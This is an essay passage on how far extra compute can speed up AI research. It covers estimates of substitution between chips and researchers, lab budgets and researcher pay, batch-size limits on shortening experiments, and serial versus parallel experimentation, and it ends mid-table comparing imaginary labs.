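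Nobody has a reliable value of *σ* for AI research. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same spending data, depending on whether they counted compute or near-frontier experiments. So people have borrowed values from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI, for example, cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4.

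### Ten times the compute, or a fifth of it

Tom Davidson's Forethought note on compute bottlenecks uses such values to calculate the "max speed", the ceiling on progress with unlimited AI labour and today's chips. If *E* is fixed at 1 and *ρ* is negative, *L* to the power *ρ* shrinks towards zero as *L* grows without limit, which leaves a ceiling of *w* to the power 1/*ρ*. With equal weights, a *ρ* of −0.4 gives a ceiling of 0.5 to the power −2.5, or a little under 6 times today's pace, and a *ρ* of −0.2 gives 32 times. The economic estimates of *ρ* that Davidson had heard of run from −1.2 to −0.15, which give ceilings from about 2 to about 100 times today's pace.

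The race for chips is the opposite case, in which compute grows and staff stays the same. With equal weights the formula is symmetrical, so the ceilings are identical. Those ceilings assume unlimited chips, which no lab will get, so finite changes are more informative. At a *ρ* of −1, ten times the compute multiplies output by 1.82, because 10 to the power −1 is 0.1, the average of 0.1 and 1 is 0.55, and 0.55 to the power −1 is 1.82. The table gives the results for other cases, with labour fixed, equal weights and no duplication.

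| *ρ* | *σ* | Speed limit with unlimited compute | Speed with 10 times the compute | Speed with 5 times the compute | Slowdown with a fifth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | none | 3.16 times | 2.24 times | 2.24 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | 2.77 times | 2.10 times | 2.38 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 times | 2.45 times | 1.97 times | 2.54 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 1.82 times | 1.67 times | 3.00 times |

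In every case, ten times the compute makes research far less than ten times faster. These speedups differ much less than the ceilings, which are the speedups from unlimited compute. People can disagree about whether unlimited compute would make research 6 or 32 times faster and still agree that ten times the compute would make it about two and a half times faster.

Under Cobb-Douglas, five times the compute speeds research up by the same factor that a fifth of the compute slows it down. Under complementarity, the loss is bigger than the gain. When *ρ* is −1, five times the compute makes research 1.67 times as fast, but a fifth of the compute makes it a third as fast. At this value of *ρ*, 1% more compute adds 0.5% to research effort at the starting mix. That falls to 0.09% after a tenfold increase in compute, when researchers are the scarce input, and rises to 0.83% after a fivefold cut,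 when compute is scarce.

If compute and labour are complements, losing access to chips sets a lab back more than gaining the same number moves it ahead. This counts against the idea that scarcity speeds up invention, though not decisively, because the formula does not account for researchers who respond to a shortage by finding a new way to work.

The equal weights are chosen for convenience, and they affect the results about as much as *ρ* does. At a *ρ* of −0.4, ten times the compute makes research 3.6 times as fast if compute has a weight of two thirds, but only 1.75 times as fast if it has a weight of one third. Duplication reduces the gains further. If *λ* were 0.5, the twofold to threefold gains in that column would shrink to between 1.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

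These speed-ups also fade, as do those from any one-off jump in this model. In the earlier example of a lab whose algorithms triple every year, with *λ* and *β* both 1, a tenfold jump in compute would eventually leave the lab about a year ahead under Cobb-Douglas, or six and a half months ahead if *ρ* were −1, provided compute and staff grew at the same rate afterwards.

Permanently faster growth in compute may not produce permanently faster progress. Suppose compute triples every year while research staff only doubles. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, research effort grows about 2.4-fold a year indefinitely. If the inputs are complements, its growth slows towards a doubling each year, because the number of researchers increasingly limits it. Each new data centre could then add less research than the last, even at a lab that keeps acquiring chips faster than its rivals.

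### Whether factories are a good guide to labs

Davidson thinks *ρ* in AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which is closer to Cobb-Douglas than nearly all the estimates from other industries. Most of the reasons in the Forethought note concern unlimited AI labour, so they need to be rechecked for the case where a human staff suddenly gets more chips.

One objection is that economists estimate *ρ* from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. Doubling a lab's compute speeds up its research 1.41-fold under Cobb-Douglas, 1.38-fold at a *ρ* of −0.4 and 1.33-fold at −1. Real data are too noisy to separate figures this close, yet the corresponding ceilings on the speed-up are infinity, 5.7 and 2. Predictions about doubling a lab's compute are therefore much safer than the ceilings, which depend almost entirely on the shape of a formula that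 economists like for its mathematical convenience.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answers would help estimate the weights and *λ*. They would help little with *ρ*, because by the same arithmetic managers would have to distinguish 1.33 times as much progress from 1.41 times, and no manager can guess that precisely. Asking about ten times the compute would work better, if managers can imagine it.

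Davidson also argues that bottlenecks ease over time. A factory that gets many new workers can't use them well until it has changed its production methods, so estimates over longer periods give a *ρ* nearer to zero. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks. Human researchers take longer, and a lab whose R&D compute triples in a year has to reorganise again before it has finished adapting to the earlier growth. The short-run values may therefore fit today's labs better than they fit the future Davidson has in mind.

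Davidson also considers the ceilings too low. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, given how much compute good researchers can save on experiments. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of these savings. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about what researchers could do, not a measurement. It also concerns how much better thinking can help a lab that is short of chips. A lab with plenty of chips but few people would have other options, such as testing every idea at nearly full size or letting a program search through thousands of settings overnight, though people would still have to come up with the ideas and interpret the results. There is no particular reason why the ceiling on gains from adding researchers should equal the ceiling on gains from adding compute, and the formula makes them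 equal only because Davidson chose equal weights.

Davidson makes two more objections, both that the formula describes the wrong thing. First, researchers need experiments, not compute as such, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given capability. This helps only if experiments don't have to grow along with frontier models. Second, labs can improve AI in several ways, including better data and better software around the model, and can choose whichever suits the inputs they have. This is a good reason to expect more flexibility than a single production method would allow. It applies equally to a lab with too many chips, which can pick the methods that use the most compute. But it raises *ρ* only if the alternative methods can improve AI by about as much.

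The case for copying *ρ* from manufacturing is weak, but the objections don't lead to a better estimate. The choice of *ρ* matters less for the race for chips than it might seem. Tenfold compute produces a gain of 2.45 with manufacturing's *ρ* of −0.4, and 3.16 with the value at the top of Davidson's range.

### Compute that does a researcher's work

All these calculations keep labour fixed while compute grows. That has become less realistic as labs have begun to use AI agents for research, because a lab can now add something like labour by using more compute to run them.

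Cunningham and colleagues separate experiment compute from two other uses. Inference compute runs the trained models that write code and propose what to try. Training compute makes those models more capable, which makes each hour of inference compute more useful. Any of the three can become a bottleneck. Human researchers can too, if the models are poor at choosing what to try. All three uses count as research compute, but they affect the supply of ideas quite differently.

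A lab's research budget also offers a way to estimate the weights. If the lab divides its budget so as to minimise costs, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. This is because managers who got more from the last dollar spent on chips than from the last dollar spent on salaries would move money until the two were equal. So in a lab that spent 60% of its research budget on experiment compute, 1% more compute would add 0.6% to research effort. If managers misjudge the value of an input, its share reflects what they believe rather than its actual effect. In either case, the shares apply only to small changes in an input and don't show what a tenfold change would do.

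The growth of total research effort is the sum of each input's growth, weighted by its share. Dividing the growth of algorithm quality by that figure gives the return to research, which is *λ*/*β* in the simple model. Labs don't publish the shares, so Cunningham and colleagues instead assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, which makes the return 1. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, the return is about 2.

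*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other central estimates, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, but it divides by the growth of research staff alone. If experiment compute also contributed and grew faster than staff, the true return would be lower.

AI agents also create an exception to the rule that faster progress needs faster-growing inputs. Better algorithms make more capable models, which add to research effort, so the pace could rise even with a fixed number of chips and people. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would happen if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, raised research effort by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point raised it by 9% in the period from February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8. Even that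 is probably too high, because it relies on Anthropic engineers' own estimate that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues add that the effect of each point has been growing. This feedback has therefore probably sped up progress already, without being strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

Tadepalli reaches a less settled conclusion with a model that divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. An acceleration without new chips occurs in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli cautions against reading that as a probability. The model includes only inference compute, and Tadepalli says it does not describe how a shortage of experiment or training compute might stop the acceleration. The elasticity between tasks, 0.61, comes from work that again draws on substitution between labour and capital in the wider economy.

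Tadepalli's reason for dividing research into tasks also applies to human staff. Few people believe that any number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The simple model implies that enough of them would, because it treats researchers as interchangeable units. If a lab is mainly short of people like Radford, a headcount overstates its supply of labour, and adding hundreds of thousands of coding agents may not help much.

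If agents can do a useful part of the work, though, the table understates the value of extra chips. Suppose a lab gets ten times its present experiment compute and uses a tenth of the new total to run agents that double its effective research labour. With a *ρ* of −1, its research goes 3.3 times as fast, compared with 1.8 times if it had used all the chips for experiments. The more strongly compute and labour complement each other, the more a lab gains by using some of its chips to run agents.

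## What spending on chips and staff implies

Most published estimates of the elasticity of substitution come from factories, but it can also be estimated from AI labs' budgets. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If labs try to keep costs down, how they changed their mix of chips and staff over those years is evidence of how easily one can replace the other.

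### From prices to an elasticity

For a lab that minimises costs, the constant-elasticity function implies that

$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{p_L}{p_E} + k$$

where *p_L* is the cost of a researcher, *p_E* the cost of a unit of experiment compute and *k* a constant. On a graph with logarithmic axes, compute per researcher should rise with the relative cost of researchers along a straight line, and the slope of that line is *σ*.

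Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff. If *σ* is 0.5, the lab buys 3.2 times as much compute per researcher, and the ratio of its compute bill to its payroll falls to about a third of what it was. If *σ* is 2, it buys 100 times as much compute per researcher, and the ratio rises tenfold. If *σ* is 1, it buys ten times as much, and the ratio doesn't change. This is the Cobb-Douglas case, in which each input's share of spending always equals its exponent.

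Ho and Whitfill used the Cobb-Douglas shortcut in their 2025 article on self-accelerating AI research. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which gives compute an exponent of 0.59. The exponent rose to about 0.75 when they counted only research staff, added their pay in shares and defined R&D more broadly, and they settled on 0.67. With that exponent, doubling experiment compute makes research 1.59 times as fast, and doubling staff makes it 1.26 times as fast. However, one year's budget is consistent with any value of *σ*.

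### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu needed many years of prices and quantities to estimate *σ*. Their data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. Their regressions use 27 company-years, although these ranges add up to only 25.

Staff numbers come from the data company PitchBook and include operations and product staff as well as researchers. Pay figures come from DeepMind's accounts up to 2023 and from OpenAI's accounts for 2016 to 2018, when it was a non-profit. Whitfill and Wu pieced together the rest of the pay data from job advertisements, news reports and websites that collect salaries. The price of compute is what a cloud company charged per operation for the chips each lab was probably using.

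Research compute was the hardest to find. For each year, Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of a company's known models, using Epoch AI's database, and reused the previous year's figure if the company released no major model. They assumed that research compute was always a third of that total, which was the ratio in OpenAI's reported spending for 2024.

The baseline regression compares each company with itself over time. Compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% rise in the relative cost of staff, so *σ* is 2.58 and the two inputs are strong substitutes.

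The second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. Whitfill and Wu define this as research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If runs a thousandth the size of the final one are informative enough, the constant is 1,000. In the regression, this amounts to adding training compute as a control. The estimate of *σ* is then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a *σ* of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

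If compute and staff have equal weights and the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, a lab that gets ten times the compute and no new staff does research 4.6 times as fast. Its research doesn't speed up at all if the elasticity is zero.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions on different parts of the data and with different methods. The table gives their estimates of *σ*, with standard errors in brackets.

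| Sample or method | Compute as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to predict relative costs | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

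The last row deals with the possibility that researchers became more productive, which would raise both their pay and the amount of compute they can use. General wages in the area affect what a lab has to pay but shouldn't otherwise affect how it does research.

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this is true only of the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, calculating the price of compute differently moves the estimate from strong substitutes to slightly below 1. The standard errors are probably also too small, because the usual method for calculating them is unreliable with only four companies. When Whitfill and Wu simulated errors in their data to reflect the guesswork in it, the standard error of the baseline estimate nearly doubled.

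### Why one definition reverses the answer

The two results don't contradict each other on what the companies did. Each year at a hypothetical lab, compute becomes 1.4 times cheaper relative to staff, research compute per employee grows 2.4-fold, and the largest training run grows 4-fold. These numbers are not far from the real trends.

| Yearly change | Compute as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
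|---|---|---|
| Price relative to staff | falls to 0.71 times | rises 2.9-fold |
| Amount per employee | rises 2.4-fold | falls to 0.6 times |
| Spending relative to payroll | rises 1.7-fold | rises 1.7-fold |
| Implied *σ* | 2.6 | 0.5 |

Both columns use the same compute bill, which rises 1.7-fold relative to the lab's payroll. If the input is compute, the lab is spending a growing share of its money on something that is getting cheaper, as it would if chips could do the work of people. If the input is near-frontier experiments, that growing share is going to something that is getting more expensive, as it would if the lab couldn't do without them. The price data don't show which account is right, because that depends on how machine learning works, specifically whether a useful experiment has to get larger as frontier models do.

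Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the baseline, but it is weak. They argue that if compute were the right input, adding training compute as a control shouldn't change the estimate of *σ*, and in their data the estimate changes completely. But they calculate research compute by dividing training compute by three, so the control appears on both sides of the equation and would have changed the estimate even if the baseline were correct.

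The same shortcut is a bigger problem for the second estimate. Controlling for training compute cancels compute out of the quantity to be explained, leaving only the number of employees. The −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, a company had about 0.1% more employees when staff were 1% more expensive relative to compute. This describes hiring at fast-growing companies and is very weak evidence of how researchers use experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" because they in effect assume a constant number of frontier experiments.

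The one-third ratio may also be far off, since all three companies in Denain and Wu's comparison spent at least three times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs. Much of the spending listed as training in OpenAI's accounts must have been on experiments. A constant error, however large, drops out of the regressions, but one that changes over time does not. Nobody has published the ratio for enough years to check whether the error changes.

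Labs used more compute per employee partly because chips got cheaper, but also because scaling laws led them to expect bigger models to be better and because investors gave them the money. The baseline regression counts the whole increase as an effect of chip prices. If the other causes account for half of it, *σ* is about 1.3 instead of 2.58.

### Whether large experiments have been scarce

In the Forethought note, Tom Davidson gives two objections to treating near-frontier experiments as the essential input. First, labs may not need them, because researchers might learn to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a lab's compute. Second, for ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments had been a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have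 slowed, and in Davidson's view it did not.

The growth rates support the premise. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, while the total number of chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of possible near-frontier experiments falls by 18% to 34% a year, or at least sevenfold over a decade. Davidson's point is stronger under the growth model than he makes it. When ideas get harder to find, even a steady pace of progress requires research effort to grow, so an essential input that shrank every year should have slowed progress sharply.

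But the world's total compute is a poor measure of what the leading labs could do. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole, so experiments must have become scarce more slowly at these labs, if they became scarce at all.

The initial number of experiments also matters. If GPT-4.5's final run cost about $350 million, an experiment 1% of its size cost about $3.5 million. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute other than final runs, enough for nearly 1,300 such experiments. It spent much of that money on other things, so the real number was much lower, but it was clearly more than a few. Even if compute and researchers are perfect complements, compute limits progress only when researchers could use more than they have. A lab that could run far more large experiments than its researchers could design might lose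 most of that surplus without slowing down.

Such a surplus doesn't last. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that the frontier labs' total staff grows two- to threefold a year. If research staff doubles every year while the number of near-frontier experiments falls by a quarter, the number of experiments per researcher falls by more than 60% a year.

Progress could have continued despite a real shortage in two other ways. Researchers got better at extrapolating from small runs, which raises the constant that Whitfill and Wu hold fixed. In that case, useful experiments didn't really become scarcer. Each increase in scale may also have exposed improvements that nobody could have found before, so that a smaller number of large experiments produced more. In that case, a lab whose runs stopped growing would lose that advantage.

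Davidson also relies on the claim that progress didn't slow, and the evidence for it is mostly average rates over several years. His reply is good evidence against Whitfill and Wu's second estimate as a description of the whole decade, but much weaker evidence about a lab in 2026, where many more researchers compete for each large run.

### An earlier estimate from image recognition

Another way to estimate the elasticity is to use researchers' output instead of prices. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) does this with image classification and object detection models published between 2012 and 2021, and its pooled estimates use 136 of them.

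The researchers compared each model's accuracy with that of the earlier models its field treated as the standard, and measured the improvement in the odds of a correct answer. Going from 80% accuracy to 84%, for example, raises the odds from 4 to 5.25, an improvement of 31%. They estimated each model's compute from the published papers. To measure each team's skill, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' track records. The network had to compress each team's track records into a single number, which they used as the measure of skill.

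In the pooled data, the exponent on compute is 0.15 to 0.18, and the exponent on researchers' skill is 0.28 to 0.30. Doubling compute goes with an 11% to 13% faster rate of improvement, and doubling skill with a 21% to 23% faster rate. Across all the models, the exponents imply that a cost-minimising lab would spend 29% to 44% of its research budget on compute. A test of the Cobb-Douglas assumption, which adds a term for any imbalance between the two inputs, gives estimates of *σ* that cluster tightly around 1.

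That is far from both of Whitfill and Wu's answers, and it has the advantage of using actual research results. But Besiroglu and colleagues' data counts only the compute used to train each published model. It omits the compute the team used to find the idea, including failed attempts, which use much of a lab's experiment compute. A bigger model usually recognises images better even if it contains no new idea, so part of the exponent reflects training compute rather than experiments. The study also provides little evidence about near-frontier experiments, because for most of these teams the published model was itself the full-size experiment.

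Frontier labs seem to spend a larger share of their research budgets on compute than these exponents imply. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion. R&D compute accounted for $4.1 billion, and after the cost of serving customers, $2.9 billion was left for everything else. Even if all of that had gone to researchers, compute would have been 59% of the research budget. The true share was higher, unless the total leaves out a large amount of stock pay. Either language models depend more on compute than image recognition did, or compute's share has risen as chips have got cheaper, which would suggest a *σ* above 1 for raw compute.

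### What researchers' pay shows

Pay for the best-known researchers rose sharply in 2025. In June, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Press reports that summer valued one researcher's package at Meta at about $250 million over four years. These figures alone don't show that labs are short of talent rather than compute.

A pay package of $250 million over four years costs $62.5 million a year, enough to rent about 3,600 H100s around the clock at $2 an hour. Meta's AI lab had roughly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half of them served research, the package would cost as much as expanding research compute by 0.7%. With a compute exponent of 0.6, that expansion would add about 0.4% to the lab's research effort, so hiring a researcher who added 0.5% would be a better use of the money. Only a company with a very large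 stock of chips could justify such an offer on these grounds, but such a company could do so easily. Fifty packages of this size would cost about $3 billion a year, while OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

High pay shows that managers believe a few people add a great deal and that more like them are hard to find. Becoming an experienced frontier researcher takes years of work on large models, and very few people have had the chance to do that work. When demand grows much faster than supply, pay rises until some bidders drop out.

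Some of the money spent on staff also pays for secrets. A researcher who knows which ideas worked or failed at a rival lab can save a new employer from repeating the experiments, so the salary is partly a payment for compute the rival has already used. Labs also pay more for a competitor's best researchers because hiring them weakens the competitor as well as strengthening the lab. Neither motive adds researchers to the industry, and both could push pay well above the value of what a person contributes to new discoveries.

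High pay offers to researchers are poor evidence that compute isn't a limit. In the constant-elasticity model, more chips make each researcher more valuable unless chips and researchers are perfect substitutes, and the effect is strongest when they are complements. We would therefore expect pay to rise at a lab that has just bought a lot of chips. The offers are also for only a handful of stars, and a lab that would pay $60 million a year for one of them might gain very little from another hundred ordinary engineers.

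The share of the budget that goes to staff is more informative than the size of the largest offers. If compute and researchers are complements and compute per researcher keeps growing, payroll should take a growing share of research spending. OpenAI's compute budget is roughly tripling in 2026, so its research payroll would have to more than triple, unless most of the extra compute goes to serving customers. The labs don't publish their research payrolls, so outsiders can't tell whether this is happening.

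### Measuring the elasticity directly

The most direct experiment Ho and Whitfill propose is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each one invents. Random assignment would avoid the problem with comparing teams inside a lab today, which is that managers give the larger budgets to the researchers they already think most promising.

Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how well algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones. The results would be directly relevant to the dispute over near-frontier experiments, because a lab that can trust small runs doesn't need many large ones. A third proposal is to measure the gains from better data and better algorithms separately. They warn that experiments won't resolve everything, partly because testing an idea at frontier scale takes a frontier lab's compute.

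An experiment that varies only compute would show how much compute matters, but it would have to vary labour too to show how well people can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, suggest giving teams random amounts of both, though they note this would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents instead of human researchers. A lab could set the same research problem many times, multiplying agent labour and chip-hours each by one, ten or a hundred, and compare the improvements. Varying the inputs this much would be enough to distinguish strong complements from Cobb-Douglas. The result might not apply to human researchers, though, because agents may run useless experiments that a good researcher would avoid, or fail to think of the ones that matter.

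No lab seems to have published such an experiment. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues cited only Whitfill and Wu's study as evidence on how well labour and experiment compute can replace each other, and called its findings inconclusive. A month later, Tadepalli cited the same study for the possibility that compute strongly complements labour, and left the role of experiment compute to future research.

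## How far more chips can shorten an experiment

A lab with ten times the chips can run ten times as many experiments at once, which helps when researchers have many separate ideas to test. If they need one result before they can design the next experiment, the lab can instead put all the chips on one experiment to finish it sooner. But shortening an experiment with chips alone is much harder than running more experiments at once.

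### Why extra chips stop saving steps

Training steps have to run in order, but many chips can share the work within a step. Each chip computes how the parameters should change based on its part of the batch, and the step uses the average of these changes. A large batch on many chips takes about as long to process as a small batch on a few, but its average is less noisy, so each update can be larger and the run needs fewer steps.

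Using more chips can greatly shorten an experiment. In 2017, researchers cut the training time of an image-recognition model from 29 hours on 8 chips to 1 hour on 256, with the same accuracy (cited in Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*).

It stops working once the average is accurate enough, because more text then barely changes it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with this formula:

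$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{D}{D_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

To reach a given performance, a run takes *S* steps and processes an amount of data *D*. The number of steps approaches its minimum, *S*min, when batches are very large, and the amount of data approaches its minimum, *D*min, when they are very small. The critical batch size is *D*min divided by *S*min. A run at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum amount of data.

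| Batch size relative to critical | Steps relative to minimum | Data relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

If each step takes the same time, a lab that moves from the first row to the second with ten times the chips finishes 5.5 times faster and uses 1.8 times the compute. Another tenfold increase in chips, from the second row to the third, makes the run only 1.8 times faster and uses 5.5 times the compute. The critical batch size is therefore a gradual transition, not a hard limit, as *LIBRA* (2026) also notes.

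Later studies measured how the critical batch size changes with the size of the run. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on model size. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found the same with a different training set-up. In both studies, the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the amount of data. A run on 100 times as much data can therefore use batches about ten times as large, but it still needs about ten times as many steps. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a scaling law with separate terms for steps and batch size that is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result.

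In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of a model from different points in its training, continued each with several batch sizes, and checked how large the batch could get before the loss suffered. This critical size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. By starting with small batches and doubling the batch size twice, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model in 43% fewer steps, with a slightly better loss. They also found that McCandlish and colleagues' shortcut for estimating the critical size, based on the noise in the averages, gave estimates that were several orders of magnitude too low. Some labs may therefore have had more room to speed up their runs than they thought.

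### Delays between chips and delays from long tasks

The time per step eventually rises as chips are added, because the chips have to combine their results after each step and the model's layers have to run in order within it. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated that in a three-month run on the technology of the time, chips would begin to spend much of their time waiting for data above about 10²⁸ FLOPs, roughly 100 times the largest run to that date. Above about 10³¹ FLOPs, the run would be impossible because even tiny messages take too long to travel. Larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, would raise these limits.

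Experiments are much smaller than that, so these limits hardly constrain a lab willing to wait three months for a result. They constrain it more if it wants the result in a week, because the steps then have to fit into less time.

Reinforcement learning has a further delay, because the model writes each attempt at a task one token at a time. Extra chips can run more attempts at once, but they do little to shorten a single long one. If every update waits for an attempt that takes two hours, 200 updates take nearly 17 days, no matter how many chips are used. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open model, says that in the stages after pretraining the chips' useful output was well below 10% of their capacity, partly because of this kind of waiting.

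Engineers can reduce the delay by letting the model start new attempts before the slowest ones finish. Larger batches also help, up to a point. Li and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with batches of 512 to 32,768 attempts per update. Up to 8,192, the model learned about as much from each attempt as it did with small batches, so it needed proportionally fewer updates. Above that, it learned less from each attempt. On the same hardware, larger batches cut the time to reach a target score by up to 29%, but only when the researchers also adjusted how much each update changed the model.

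### How long experiments take

Technical reports on smaller models give some typical durations. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, gives them for small tests and the larger runs that check them. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) times a test of different rules for adjusting parameters. Durations of final runs are available for EngGPT2, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and a model from Ai2 (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The *SmolLM3* announcement gives 24 days, but the company's later playbook gives 30.

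| Run | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Data test, 30 million parameters | 1 | 12 minutes |
| Optimiser test, 7 billion parameters (1 billion active) | 8 | 9.5 hours |
| Check of a data mix, 1 billion parameters | 16 | 15 hours |
| Check of a data mix, 4 billion parameters | 32 | 2.2 days |
| EngGPT2, main training phase | up to 512 | 23 days |
| SmolLM3, pretraining | 384 | 24–30 days |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters, all stages | up to 1,024 | 56 days |

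About 9 of Olmo 3's 56 days were for the stages after pretraining. The team later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days to produce a better version.

Frontier labs rarely publish how long their training runs take, least of all for confirming runs. If a final run takes 100 days, a test with 1% of its compute would take ten days on a tenth of the chips. The test may not run efficiently on many more chips than that, because training on less data has a smaller critical batch size.

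Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, so labs have used their extra chips to train bigger models rather than to finish sooner. Epoch expects this growth to end when runs last around nine months, which would happen in about 2027 on the current trend. Instead of training for longer than that, a lab would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms.

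### A six-week chain with ten times the chips

Suppose a team needs four experiments, each designed from the results of the one before. Together they take 42 days, 24 of them for training. In the other 18, people write and check code, study the results and decide what to do next. One of the experiments is a reinforcement learning test that takes six days, four of them spent waiting for long attempts to finish. If the team then gets ten times as many chips, the time it saves depends on whether its batches were a tenth of the critical batch size or already at it.

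| Part of the chain | Days now | Days with 10 times the chips, from a tenth of the critical size | Days with 10 times the chips, from the critical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's work on all four experiments | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Small pretraining test | 2 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Larger pretraining test | 4 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Reinforcement learning test | 6 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Confirming run | 12 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
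| Total | 42 | 26 | 33 |

The pretraining runs get much shorter in the better case, but the whole chain gets only 1.6 times faster, or 1.3 times in the worse case. Even with unlimited chips, it would still take about 24 days. The durations are invented, and a team that now waits in a queue for chips would also save that time. But any chain with this much human work will have a similar speedup.

The team could instead use the chips to run ten such chains at the old speed, if it had the people for them.

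### Learning in sequence and learning at once

Researchers usually learn more from ten experiments run one after another than from ten run at once, because they can use each result to choose the next test. Suppose a researcher wants to find the best of 1,000 possible values for a setting, and each experiment shows whether the best value is higher or lower than the one tested. If the researcher runs one experiment at a time, ten are enough, since each halves the range. Running ten at once cuts the range only to an eleventh, which leaves about 90 candidates, and the researcher needs three such rounds to finish. So ten times the chips make this search a little over three times faster, and it uses 30 experiments instead of 10.

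In real research, people often can't choose the later experiments until they have seen the earlier results. A lab can try to save time by running every plausible follow-up before the first result is in. If each result leaves two options for the next experiment, covering four stages at once takes 15 experiments. With ten options, it takes 1,111, and researchers have to write the code for all of them.

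Changes to a model also interact, so a change that helps the old recipe may do nothing for the new one. Hugging Face warns against exhaustive searches for this reason, and says fast iteration is what consistently sets successful teams apart. It expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so every year. This is the judgement of experienced engineers rather than a measurement, and teams that train more often usually have more chips too.

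Parallel runs are nearly as good as runs done one after another when the results vary smoothly with the settings, because researchers can fit a curve to all the results and use it to find the best settings. *LinMix* trained as many as 2,048 small models at a time on different mixes of data. At 0.2 chip-hours each, 2,048 models would take one chip 17 days, or 2,048 chips 12 minutes. Better analysis also reduces the number of runs needed. Schaipp recovered a known rule for the best batch size from 28% of the original training runs by also using the results from poorly chosen batch sizes.

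Adaptive search can get much of the benefit of running experiments one after another in only a few rounds. A program starts many runs, stops the weakest early and gives their chips to the rest, or to new runs with settings close to the best ones. This suits questions with numerical answers, such as how large each update should be. It helps much less when someone has to explain a puzzling result. A lab can test unrelated ideas at the same time, at least until it combines them.

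### The slow company and the slow researchers

Some of the debate about serial time relies on imaginary labs. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
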